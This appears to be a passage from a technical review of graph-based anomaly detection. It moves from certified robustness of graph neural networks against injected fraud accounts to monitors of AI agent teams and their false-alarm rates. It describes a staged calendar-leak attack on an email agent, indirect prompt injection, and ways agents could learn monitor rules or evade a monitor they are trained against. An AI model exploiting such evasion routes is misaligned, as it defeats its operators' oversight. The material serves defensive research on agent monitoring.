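Edge deletion alone gives almost no protection against new accounts. Ten accounts with five edges each add 50 edges, and even at *p* = 0.9 the chance of deleting them all is about 0.5%. Lai and colleagues therefore delete whole nodes as well, each with probability $p_n$, and edges with probability $p_e$. The chance that ρ new nodes with τ edges each lose every connection is then

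$$\tilde{p} = \Big(p_n + (1-p_n)\,(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}$$

A new node loses all its edges if the copy deletes the node, or if every edge is deleted, either directly or because the node at its other end is deleted. The verdict holds under the same condition as before, with $\tilde{p}$ in place of $p^r$, so $\tilde{p}$ must be above one half even when the vote is unanimous. If the node and edge deletion probabilities are both 0.9, $\tilde{p}$ for the ten accounts is 95%.

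Lai and colleagues tested this on a citation network of 2,995 papers, with up to five edges for each new node:

| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy against 10 new nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting edges only | 80.9% | 0% |
| Deleting edges and nodes | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Deleting edges and nodes, attack before training | 81.9% | 55.4% |

The apparently excellent result in the second row probably depends on hiding most of the graph. With both probabilities at 0.9, an edge remains only if neither it nor either of its nodes is hidden, which happens one time in a thousand. A typical copy would keep about eight of the graph's 8,416 edges. The researchers kept only settings that were more accurate than a model without edges, so the graph still adds some accuracy. An undefended network reached 81.6%, about eight points higher than the network with the guarantee.

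The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. The results in the first two rows used 100,000 random copies, and the result in the third required training a new model for each of 1,000 copies. Because the votes come from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

Results were much worse on film recommendations, a task closer to fake reviews. Without an attack, about 2.1 of every ten films the smoothed system recommended matched the user's actual choices. Against ten fake users with ten ratings each, in a dataset of 943 users, the system could guarantee only 0.2 matches per ten recommendations.

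A low certified accuracy doesn't mean that a successful attack exists. Against 50 new nodes, one version had a certified accuracy of 2.1% on the citation network but an accuracy of 76.2% under an actual attack. The undefended model had 76.4% under the same attack, so the attack was weak. The true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 2.1% and 76.2%.

### One attack, many targets

These certificates treat each node separately, as if the attacker could build a different graph for every target, but a real attacker has to use one graph for all of them. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) calculate the maximum number of verdicts, out of 100 targets, that a single attack could change. They assume that a verdict changes once the probability of the target receiving any message from an injected node exceeds a threshold, then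 look for the allocation of edges that affects the most targets. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so they solve an easier version that can overestimate the number of changed verdicts but not underestimate it.

On a network of 2,110 papers with 140 new nodes added, each with four edges, certifying the targets jointly guaranteed 81.2% of them, while certifying them separately guaranteed none. The calculation took about a minute.

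A bound on the total number of changed verdicts is useful to a platform that wants to limit the total damage, but less useful against a gang. If an attack can change at most 19 of 100 verdicts, a gang of five might still hide all its members by using the whole budget on them. For each member, the relevant certificate is the separate one, which had already failed at this budget.

### Newer certificates, with and without random copies

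Several recent methods replace random copies with a fixed division of the graph. *AGNNCert* (2025) uses this division to protect a trained detector, and its guarantee is certain instead of 99% likely. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the idea to training data. Both cover combined changes to edges, nodes and features.

To guard against tampering with training data, the defender divides the edges into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. A formula assigns each edge to a part based on its two nodes, so adding or deleting one edge affects only one model. Each changed vote narrows the lead by at most two, so the verdict holds until the number of added or deleted edges reaches about half the lead. If 500 of 800 models vote "fraud" and 300 vote "honest", it takes about 100 such changes to reverse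 the result. Moving an edge can affect two models, so 50 rerouted payments could be enough.

However, each model receives very little data. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, found that splitting a citation network into more than 50 parts left almost no connections within each part. They call the 2025 guarantee for edges vacuous because a model that ignores edges, and so is unaffected by any change to them, has a higher accuracy than the one guaranteed.

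In their solution, each model predicts the nodes' classes and adds edges between nodes that it assigns to the same class with high confidence. Without an attack, this raised accuracy to about 76%, compared with roughly 79% for a single undivided model. They used up to 800 parts, which limits any guarantee to 400 changed edges. The method can also protect against false labels, such as undetected laundering that a bank has labelled as honest.

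But the added edges help only if nodes of the same class tend to connect, whereas fraudsters mostly deal with honest people. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that adding edges also takes too much computation on large networks. Their guarantee for labels does work on larger graphs.

*AuditVotes* (2025) aims to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and notes that the trade-off affects both random copies and fixed divisions. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) does not use voting. It calculates a region that contains every output the network could produce when features change by a limited amount, and checks that the same class wins throughout the region. Since it covers edge features, a similar method might one day guarantee a verdict against small changes in payment amounts. So far the tests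 cover power grids of up to 118 nodes and two small benchmarks.

### Certified budgets and real rings

Bahi describes current certificates as limited to restricted attacks and modest budgets. A certificate that holds for up to six added edges would cover the fraudster in the earlier example, who hid a fake review behind four bland ones, but not the launderers in the rerouting study, where redirecting 5% of illicit payments took about 80 redirections, each removing one edge and adding another.

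Fraud gangs can go further beyond the limit. MonTi's average attack on the review data added 25 nodes with about 85 edges each. With both deletion probabilities at 0.9, the chance that all these edges disappear is about 23%, below the 50% needed to guarantee any verdict. *AGNNCert* notes the same weakness in its own method, since a few new nodes with many edges can exceed the certified budget.

Guarantees for anomaly detectors are harder to find. Lai's (2025) thesis, *Trustworthy Graph Learning*, attacks anomaly detectors based on random walks, but its certificates are for node classification and recommendations. Smoothing could in principle work with any detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict, but its random deletions would erase many anomalies. For example, the account that OddBall scored as highly unusual has 20 neighbours who all deal with each other. If each edge has a 90% chance of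 deletion, the account keeps two neighbours on average, and the expected number of edges between its remaining neighbours is 190 × 0.1³, or 0.19, so OddBall would rarely score it as unusual.

A platform can also close part of the gap by restricting the attacker. MonTi's attack on the insurance data used 19 new nodes with about seven edges each, and the chance that all 19 nodes disappear is 88%. A smoothed detector could guarantee a verdict against that attack if at least 57% of the copies agreed on it. If the review platform limited each new account to seven edges, the chance that all 25 new nodes in the attack there disappear would rise from 23% to 84%. The fraudsters could open more accounts in response, but under that limit they would need more than 100 to bring the chance below half.

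## Watching the activity of AI agents

A review platform can strengthen its guarantees by capping how many links a new account makes. A company that runs AI agents can impose much tighter limits, because it decides what its agents can do. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as an email account or a web browser. Agents often work in teams, and monitoring software can record their messages, tool calls and data accesses as an agent activity graph.

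### How a team's work becomes a graph

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, use an email assistant with three agents as an example. A Classifier decides how urgent each incoming email is, a Summarizer reports urgent ones to the user, and a Responder answers some of the others. Their tools fetch email, send email and look up the user's calendar. In one test, an email marked as unimportant asked what the user was doing at that moment. The Responder checked the calendar and replied that he was busy with his wife's dinner. In simplified form, the run left these edges:

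| Source | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Email listener | delivers the email to | Classifier |
| Classifier | passes it, labelled low priority, to | Responder |
| Responder | queries | Calendar |
| Calendar | returns the evening's appointment to | Responder |
| Responder | sends a reply through | Email sender |

Each agent's node also records its role and the tools it may use, and each edge records the time and content of the message or call. He and colleagues draw one graph showing every interaction the system's configuration allows and another showing what happens in each run. An edge that appears only in the second graph, such as the Summarizer sending an email, would be an obvious violation.

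The calendar leak contains no such edge. The graph would have had the same shape if a colleague had asked to meet that evening and the Responder had checked the calendar and declined, so only the content of the messages distinguishes that refusal from a disclosure to a stranger.

Agent teams also fail when there is no attacker. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, divide faults into those within one agent, such as calling a tool with malformed arguments, and those between agents, such as delegating a task in an endless chain. They argue that ordinary log analysis misses many of these faults because a badly planned task can finish without a technical error. Agent monitors therefore have to look for both mistakes and misconduct, which most published tests count together.

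### SentinelAgent and GUARDIAN

SentinelAgent builds the graph while the team works. Language models trained as safety classifiers check the content of individual nodes and edges, and rules check permissions. The software also compares sequences of steps with a library of known attack paths. When a sequence matches, SentinelAgent repeats the content checks with a stricter threshold, and if these still find nothing, it refers the case to a person. A language model drafts the library from the team's configuration, and security experts correct it.

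He and colleagues tested SentinelAgent on the email assistant and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent team from Microsoft. It detected the attacks they staged, including the calendar leak. These tests were case studies that reported no detection or false-alarm rates, and no attacker adapted to the monitor. Their warning signs for the email assistant include the step from Classifier to Responder, which also occurs in two of the assistant's three normal workflows. They assume that nobody can compromise SentinelAgent itself, but acknowledge that its language model may be vulnerable to adversarial input.

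Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, study teams whose agents all answer the same question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Each agent in each round is a node, so four agents and three rounds give 12 nodes. Edges connect each answer to the agents that read it in the next round. A language model turns each answer into a vector, and a GNN combined with a model of earlier rounds compresses the graph. GUARDIAN then tries to rebuild the graph from the compressed version. It trains by minimising a loss whose main part is

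$$L = \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{edges}}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of agent *i*'s answer, $\hat{x}_i$ is the rebuilt vector, $L_{\text{edges}}$ measures errors in the rebuilt edges and α sets the balance between them. Agents that GUARDIAN rebuilds poorly get high anomaly scores, and it removes the highest-scoring one before the next round. On one maths question it removed an agent that the researchers had corrupted, then one that had made up part of its answer. The remaining two agreed on the correct answer.

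The main test measured how often the team answered correctly. It used GPT-4o and corrupted one randomly chosen agent in the first round. Teams of four agents got 72.1% of maths questions right with GUARDIAN and 45.2% in an ordinary debate. But DyLAN, which organises agents but includes no defence, reached 70.3%. In another test, with an older model and errors that arose without an attacker, accuracy with GUARDIAN fell from 56.2% for four agents to 45.5% for seven, while accuracy with a version that ignored earlier rounds rose from 49.3% to 53.2%.

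Zhou and colleagues chose the agents and messages to corrupt at random, so they did not test GUARDIAN against an adaptive evader either. Removing an agent every round does little harm when all four do the same job, but an email assistant that lost its only Responder would stop answering.

A single vector for a whole answer may also hide small but important errors, such as a date off by one year. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) criticises earlier graph defences for relying on such sentence-level features and adds a finer level of detail.

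### Tracing an error to its source

An agent that believes a false message can pass it on in good faith. *INFA-Guard* (2026) therefore trains a GNN to distinguish attacking agents from those they have infected, so that the operator can stop the former and restore the latter. *PropGuard* (2026) scores each agent in each round, and an example with eight agents shows why the timing matters:

| | Three attackers | Five honest agents |
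|---|---|---|
| First round | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Second round | 1.00 | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| Third round | 1.00 | 0.62 to 0.93 |

Honest agents can be perfectly separated from attackers in the first round, but by the third they look almost as suspicious. PropGuard starts from the earliest high scores, and a language model then reads the surrounding messages to find where the harm began.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) had agents solve puzzles modelled on escape rooms, where each step has a known right answer, so software can label mistakes automatically. Detectors found the first mistake in a chain slightly less often than similar mistakes that occurred alone. The hardest errors to detect were in choosing which puzzle to solve next, which requires planning far ahead.

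Ma and colleagues compared 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about 20% of them mistaken. XGBoost, trained on labelled mistakes, had a ROC-AUC of 0.88. The best graph method trained only on normal actions reached 0.70, and another scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Language models that judged actions without examples scored at most 0.60. None of these agents was trying to hide anything, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch deliberate evasion. They suggest, however, that labels matter more than the choice of a graph.

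### Does the graph itself help?

A later detector, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, scores a whole run at once. It learns from normal runs and from altered copies of them. Some alterations are harmless, such as swapping two independent steps. Others break one rule of normal work, for example by taking data from an unexpected source or retrying too many times. After training, Skynet turns each run into a vector *z* and summarises the normal runs by 150 typical points $c_k$. The score of a new run is its squared distance from the closest one:

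$$S = \min_{k}\ \|z - c_k\|^2$$

Using many points matters because normal runs differ from each other. In a separate test of Skynet's components, recall fell from 95% to 66% when it used a single point.

In the main test, Skynet caught 89% of 808 failed or attacked runs and flagged 0.89% of normal ones. GUARDIAN caught 50% and flagged 0.18% of normal ones. On the most varied of the three collections of bad runs, GUARDIAN caught only 18%. Skynet was weaker against indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page mislead an agent. It caught 74% of those runs, and Zhang and colleagues say this is because they closely resemble normal ones.

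The normal runs came from a different dataset from the failed and attacked runs, so a detector could score well partly by recognising which dataset a run came from. Zhang and colleagues removed text and differences in graph size from the data for the competing graph detectors, but other differences may remain. A stronger test would use normal and harmful runs of the same tasks by the same agents.

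*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an apparent gain from graph information can easily come from a shortcut, such as run length. In a set of 376 programming runs, the failed runs tended to be shorter. Adding information about how steps depended on each other raised ROC-AUC by 0.147 over a simple model of run length and event counts. Over a more flexible model of the same features, it changed ROC-AUC by −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. On customer service tasks, the gain was about 0.045 over either model.

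A simplified version of GUARDIAN scored 0.767 on the programming runs, and a standard detector that used only a table of counts scored 0.765. The simplified version lacks parts of the published design, so the full system might do better. But there is little evidence yet that a graph would help an operator who already counts events to detect ordinary failures. Graphs are more clearly useful for showing where a piece of data came from and which accounts belong together.

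### The graph of customer accounts

An AI company also sees a graph whose nodes are its customers' accounts. Edges can join accounts that share a network address, a payment method or an unusual pattern of requests. Like a bank's customers, the people behind these accounts are outsiders, and the company cannot inspect their computers or repeat their actions.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these customers to distill Claude. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could also produce.

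TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. One network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its traffic with unrelated customer requests, a form of camouflage. The requests themselves also helped identify the accounts, because their volume, structure and focus differed from normal use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*.

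A shared address would be weak evidence by itself, so the company needs to combine it with other kinds. If the company applied FRAUDAR's formula to links between accounts and network addresses, a family of five accounts at one address would score 5 × 0.434 / 6, or about 0.36. A network of 20,000 accounts at one address would score only about 0.10, because the formula gives less weight to links to an address that many accounts share. This weighting would protect a university whose students share an address, but here it hides the large network.

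The law and policy site Just Security reports that other accounts in the campaigns replaced the banned ones within hours. Anthropic's response included tools to detect coordinated accounts and stronger identity checks for some types of account, which make replacements more expensive. The published figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic found, so they don't show how many others it missed or how many honest customers its methods would flag.

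### Records the agent cannot write

An AI agent controls its own account of what it did, so an operator has reason to collect records from the tools and the computer instead of asking the agent. Similarly, maritime authorities check a ship's reported position against radar because the crew controls the report.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor that relies on the agent to report where its data came from. The agent reports these sources in extra fields that the software adds to each tool. Before each tool call, the software builds a graph of where every value in the call came from and blocks calls that don't fit known legitimate runs. This check is useful because it can distinguish a payment to an account number from the company's directory from a payment to one in a stranger's email, but it depends on the agent reporting the sources correctly.

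*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests a monitor that trusts a value only if it comes from a tool's response to a lookup that the agent actually made. An earlier version also accepted text that merely looked like a tool's response. The stricter rule stopped the one evasion tested, and neither detection nor false alarms changed.

A detector with better records can still be inaccurate. On one benchmark, the monitor in that study caught 69% to 80% of attacks but raised alarms on 26% to 44% of harmless activity, depending on how the researchers classified the tools. A trustworthy record can also describe a harmful act that breaks no rule about sources, as in the calendar leak, where the appointment came from a genuine lookup.

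SentinelAgent and Skynet assume that their records are intact. Zhang and colleagues rely on ordinary security measures within an organisation, and on cryptographic evidence when an outside service does part of the work. An operator that lacks either can't expect the published results to hold.

### Joining sessions and accounts

An agent may read a document on Monday, store a note about it, and act on the note on Thursday. If the monitor starts a new graph for each session, Thursday's graph won't show where the note came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which keeps the history of each piece of data when an agent stores it and restores that history when the agent retrieves it. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that its designers built themselves, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows it should have found, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were correct. It examines runs afterwards,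 so it helps investigators more than it prevents harm.

*GRAD* (2026) also uses graphs to look for malicious intent spread over several interactions. For customer accounts, Anthropic's case is the best evidence that joining records helps, because most of the 24,000 accounts might have looked unremarkable on their own.

Summaries of whole graphs can already hide a small computer intrusion, and a graph that joins a month of an agent's work would make that problem worse. It is probably better to keep the long record but score small parts of it, such as everything that can be traced back to one document. Longer records also hold more private data about users. Each AI company sees only its own customers, and Anthropic needed other companies' reports to corroborate some of its findings.

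### Tests with informed attackers

Detectors for computer intrusions looked robust until researchers designed an attack for them, and agent monitors have barely begun such tests:

| Study | Attacks in the test | Attacker adapts to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, SentinelAgent | A few staged scenarios | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, GUARDIAN | Random agents or messages corrupted | No |
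| Zhang and colleagues, Skynet | Recorded runs from three public collections | No |
| *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* | Recorded attacks and one evasion of the rule on sources | Partly |

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) varied the share of compromised agents from 0 to 40%. Adding attackers tests how a detector copes with a larger attack, but not how it copes with attackers who have studied it. Recorded attacks have a similar limit because their creators designed them for a different target.

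The test data needs checking too. One source in *CatchBench* lists the tools an agent may use and labels those it doesn't need. A rule that kept the first tool on each list and flagged the rest found all 510 unnecessary tools without error, because the necessary tool always came first. Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real runs and then rejected their own data as evidence, partly because a trivial rule could find one set of faults from a mark left by the editing. An evaluator should try such rules on the data before concluding that a detector can recognize misconduct.

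The operator also has to repeat its tests when the agents change, because Ma and colleagues found that some detectors performed very differently depending on which language model the agents used.

### False alarms when misconduct is rare

Skynet's precision in its main test was 99%, but 59% of the runs in that test were bad. When the test included only one bad run among the 562 normal ones, as it did for the rarest types of failure, precision fell to 17%. Suppose an operator has 100,000 runs a day and 10 of them involve serious misconduct:

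| | Skynet | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 89% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.89% | 0.18% |
| Bad runs caught per day | 9 | 5 |
| False alarms per day | 890 | 180 |
| Precision | 1.0% | 2.7% |

GUARDIAN misses half of the misconduct, but its alerts are correct more often than Skynet's. Both false-alarm rates are uncertain because, in the 562 normal runs, Skynet raised only five false alarms and GUARDIAN only one. The 95% confidence interval for Skynet's rate is about 0.3% to 2%, or roughly 300 to 2,000 false alarms a day.

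An operator of AI agents can handle more false alarms than a bank because software can hold a single tool call for a second check with little disruption, while a bank that delays a payment may harm a customer. Agent-Sentry uses a fast classifier that allows or blocks the clear cases and passes only the ambiguous ones to a further check. Cost is a good reason for this arrangement, since detectors based on language models cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional ones in the comparison by Ma and colleagues.

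The second check reduces false alarms only if it uses different evidence from the first. If both checks flag work for being unusual, they will stop the same harmless runs, and an agent with an unusual but legitimate task will face repeated delays. The first check also limits recall, because misconduct that it allows never reaches the second.

### What secrecy can protect

Secret thresholds may have helped the Danish bank Spar Nord, and an operator can also keep its thresholds and some of its test cases private. The general design is harder to keep secret because researchers publish how these detectors work and often release their code and data.

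Published tests also lose value over time because their text may enter the training data of later models. To address this, Ma and colleagues designed MAADBench to generate new tasks from about 10^37 possible combinations and label them automatically. An operator could refresh its private tests in the same way.

Blocking an action also gives away information. Launderers get slow feedback, but an agent can tell at once that a tool call has failed. The operator still has to block dangerous calls, so it should assume that parts of its rules will become known, and it should choose a monitor that works anyway.

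### What an operator can do that a bank cannot

The comparison with banks is too pessimistic in some ways. A bank can't forbid a customer to deal with strangers, but an operator can let the Responder see only whether the user is free, not the appointment details. The Responder then can't leak those details, whatever it writes. This restriction works even against an evader that every detector would miss.

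An operator can also find causes by experiment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, give a definition of a faulty step that relies on this. If σ is the record of a failed run, *g*(σ, *i*) is the run with step *i* corrected, and *f* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then step *i* is faulty when

$$f(\sigma) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f\big(g(\sigma, i)\big) = 1$$

Banks cannot replay a month of a customer's activity with one payment changed. Wang and colleagues consider the definition too narrow because the instructions given before the first step also affect the result, and because a run that finishes normally can still give a wrong answer.

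A re-run can also succeed by chance. If an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts without any correction, one successful re-run after correcting a step proves little. Nine successes in ten re-runs would be strong evidence that the correction helped, because chance alone would produce at least nine in only about one of 7,000 such experiments.

PropGuard replays the steps that a harmful message influenced, which works for a conversation among agents but can't unsend an email that has reached a stranger. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes recovery as a remaining challenge and recommends that future systems undo unsafe changes and replay work from safe checkpoints. Until systems can do this, an operator has to pause risky actions before they happen.

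Labels are also easier to get for agents' actions than for payments. A bank seldom learns the truth about payments that nobody investigated, but an agent's operator can create tasks with known answers, plant faults and record exactly which steps went wrong. The large gap in MAADBench between detectors with and without labels suggests that this advantage matters. It is smaller if the planted faults are unlike real misconduct, or if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

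Some operators can also monitor an agent's activations, the numbers its model computes internally while producing text. *When Agents Go Rogue* presents a detector that uses them. A bank has no comparable view of a customer's thinking, and a company that rents another firm's model usually has no access to the model's activations.

### What an agent may learn about its monitor

In other ways the comparison is too optimistic. Few launderers read research on GNNs, but a language model may have learned from the same papers and code that the monitor's designers used. Agents in a team may also share one model and therefore the same faults. A detector such as GUARDIAN looks for the agent that differs from the others, so it might miss a fault they all share.

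In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Training creates a further risk that banks don't face. If a developer penalises an agent whenever the monitor raises an alert, the agent can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The training rewards both equally, so fewer alerts would be poor evidence of better behaviour. Chen and colleagues deliberately trained a language model for evasion by rewarding it for lowering a laundering detector's performance, but an agent penalised for alerts could learn something similar without its developer intending it.

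A developer could use a second monitor only for testing. If the training monitor raised fewer alerts but the second monitor didn't, the developer would have reason to suspect evasion. If both raised fewer alerts, the result would be harder to interpret. In the laundering experiment, edits learned against a tree-based detector also lowered the performance of a GNN that wasn't used in training. The developer would still need evidence that doesn't depend on either monitor's score, such as planted test cases with known answers or a direct check of what the agent changed.
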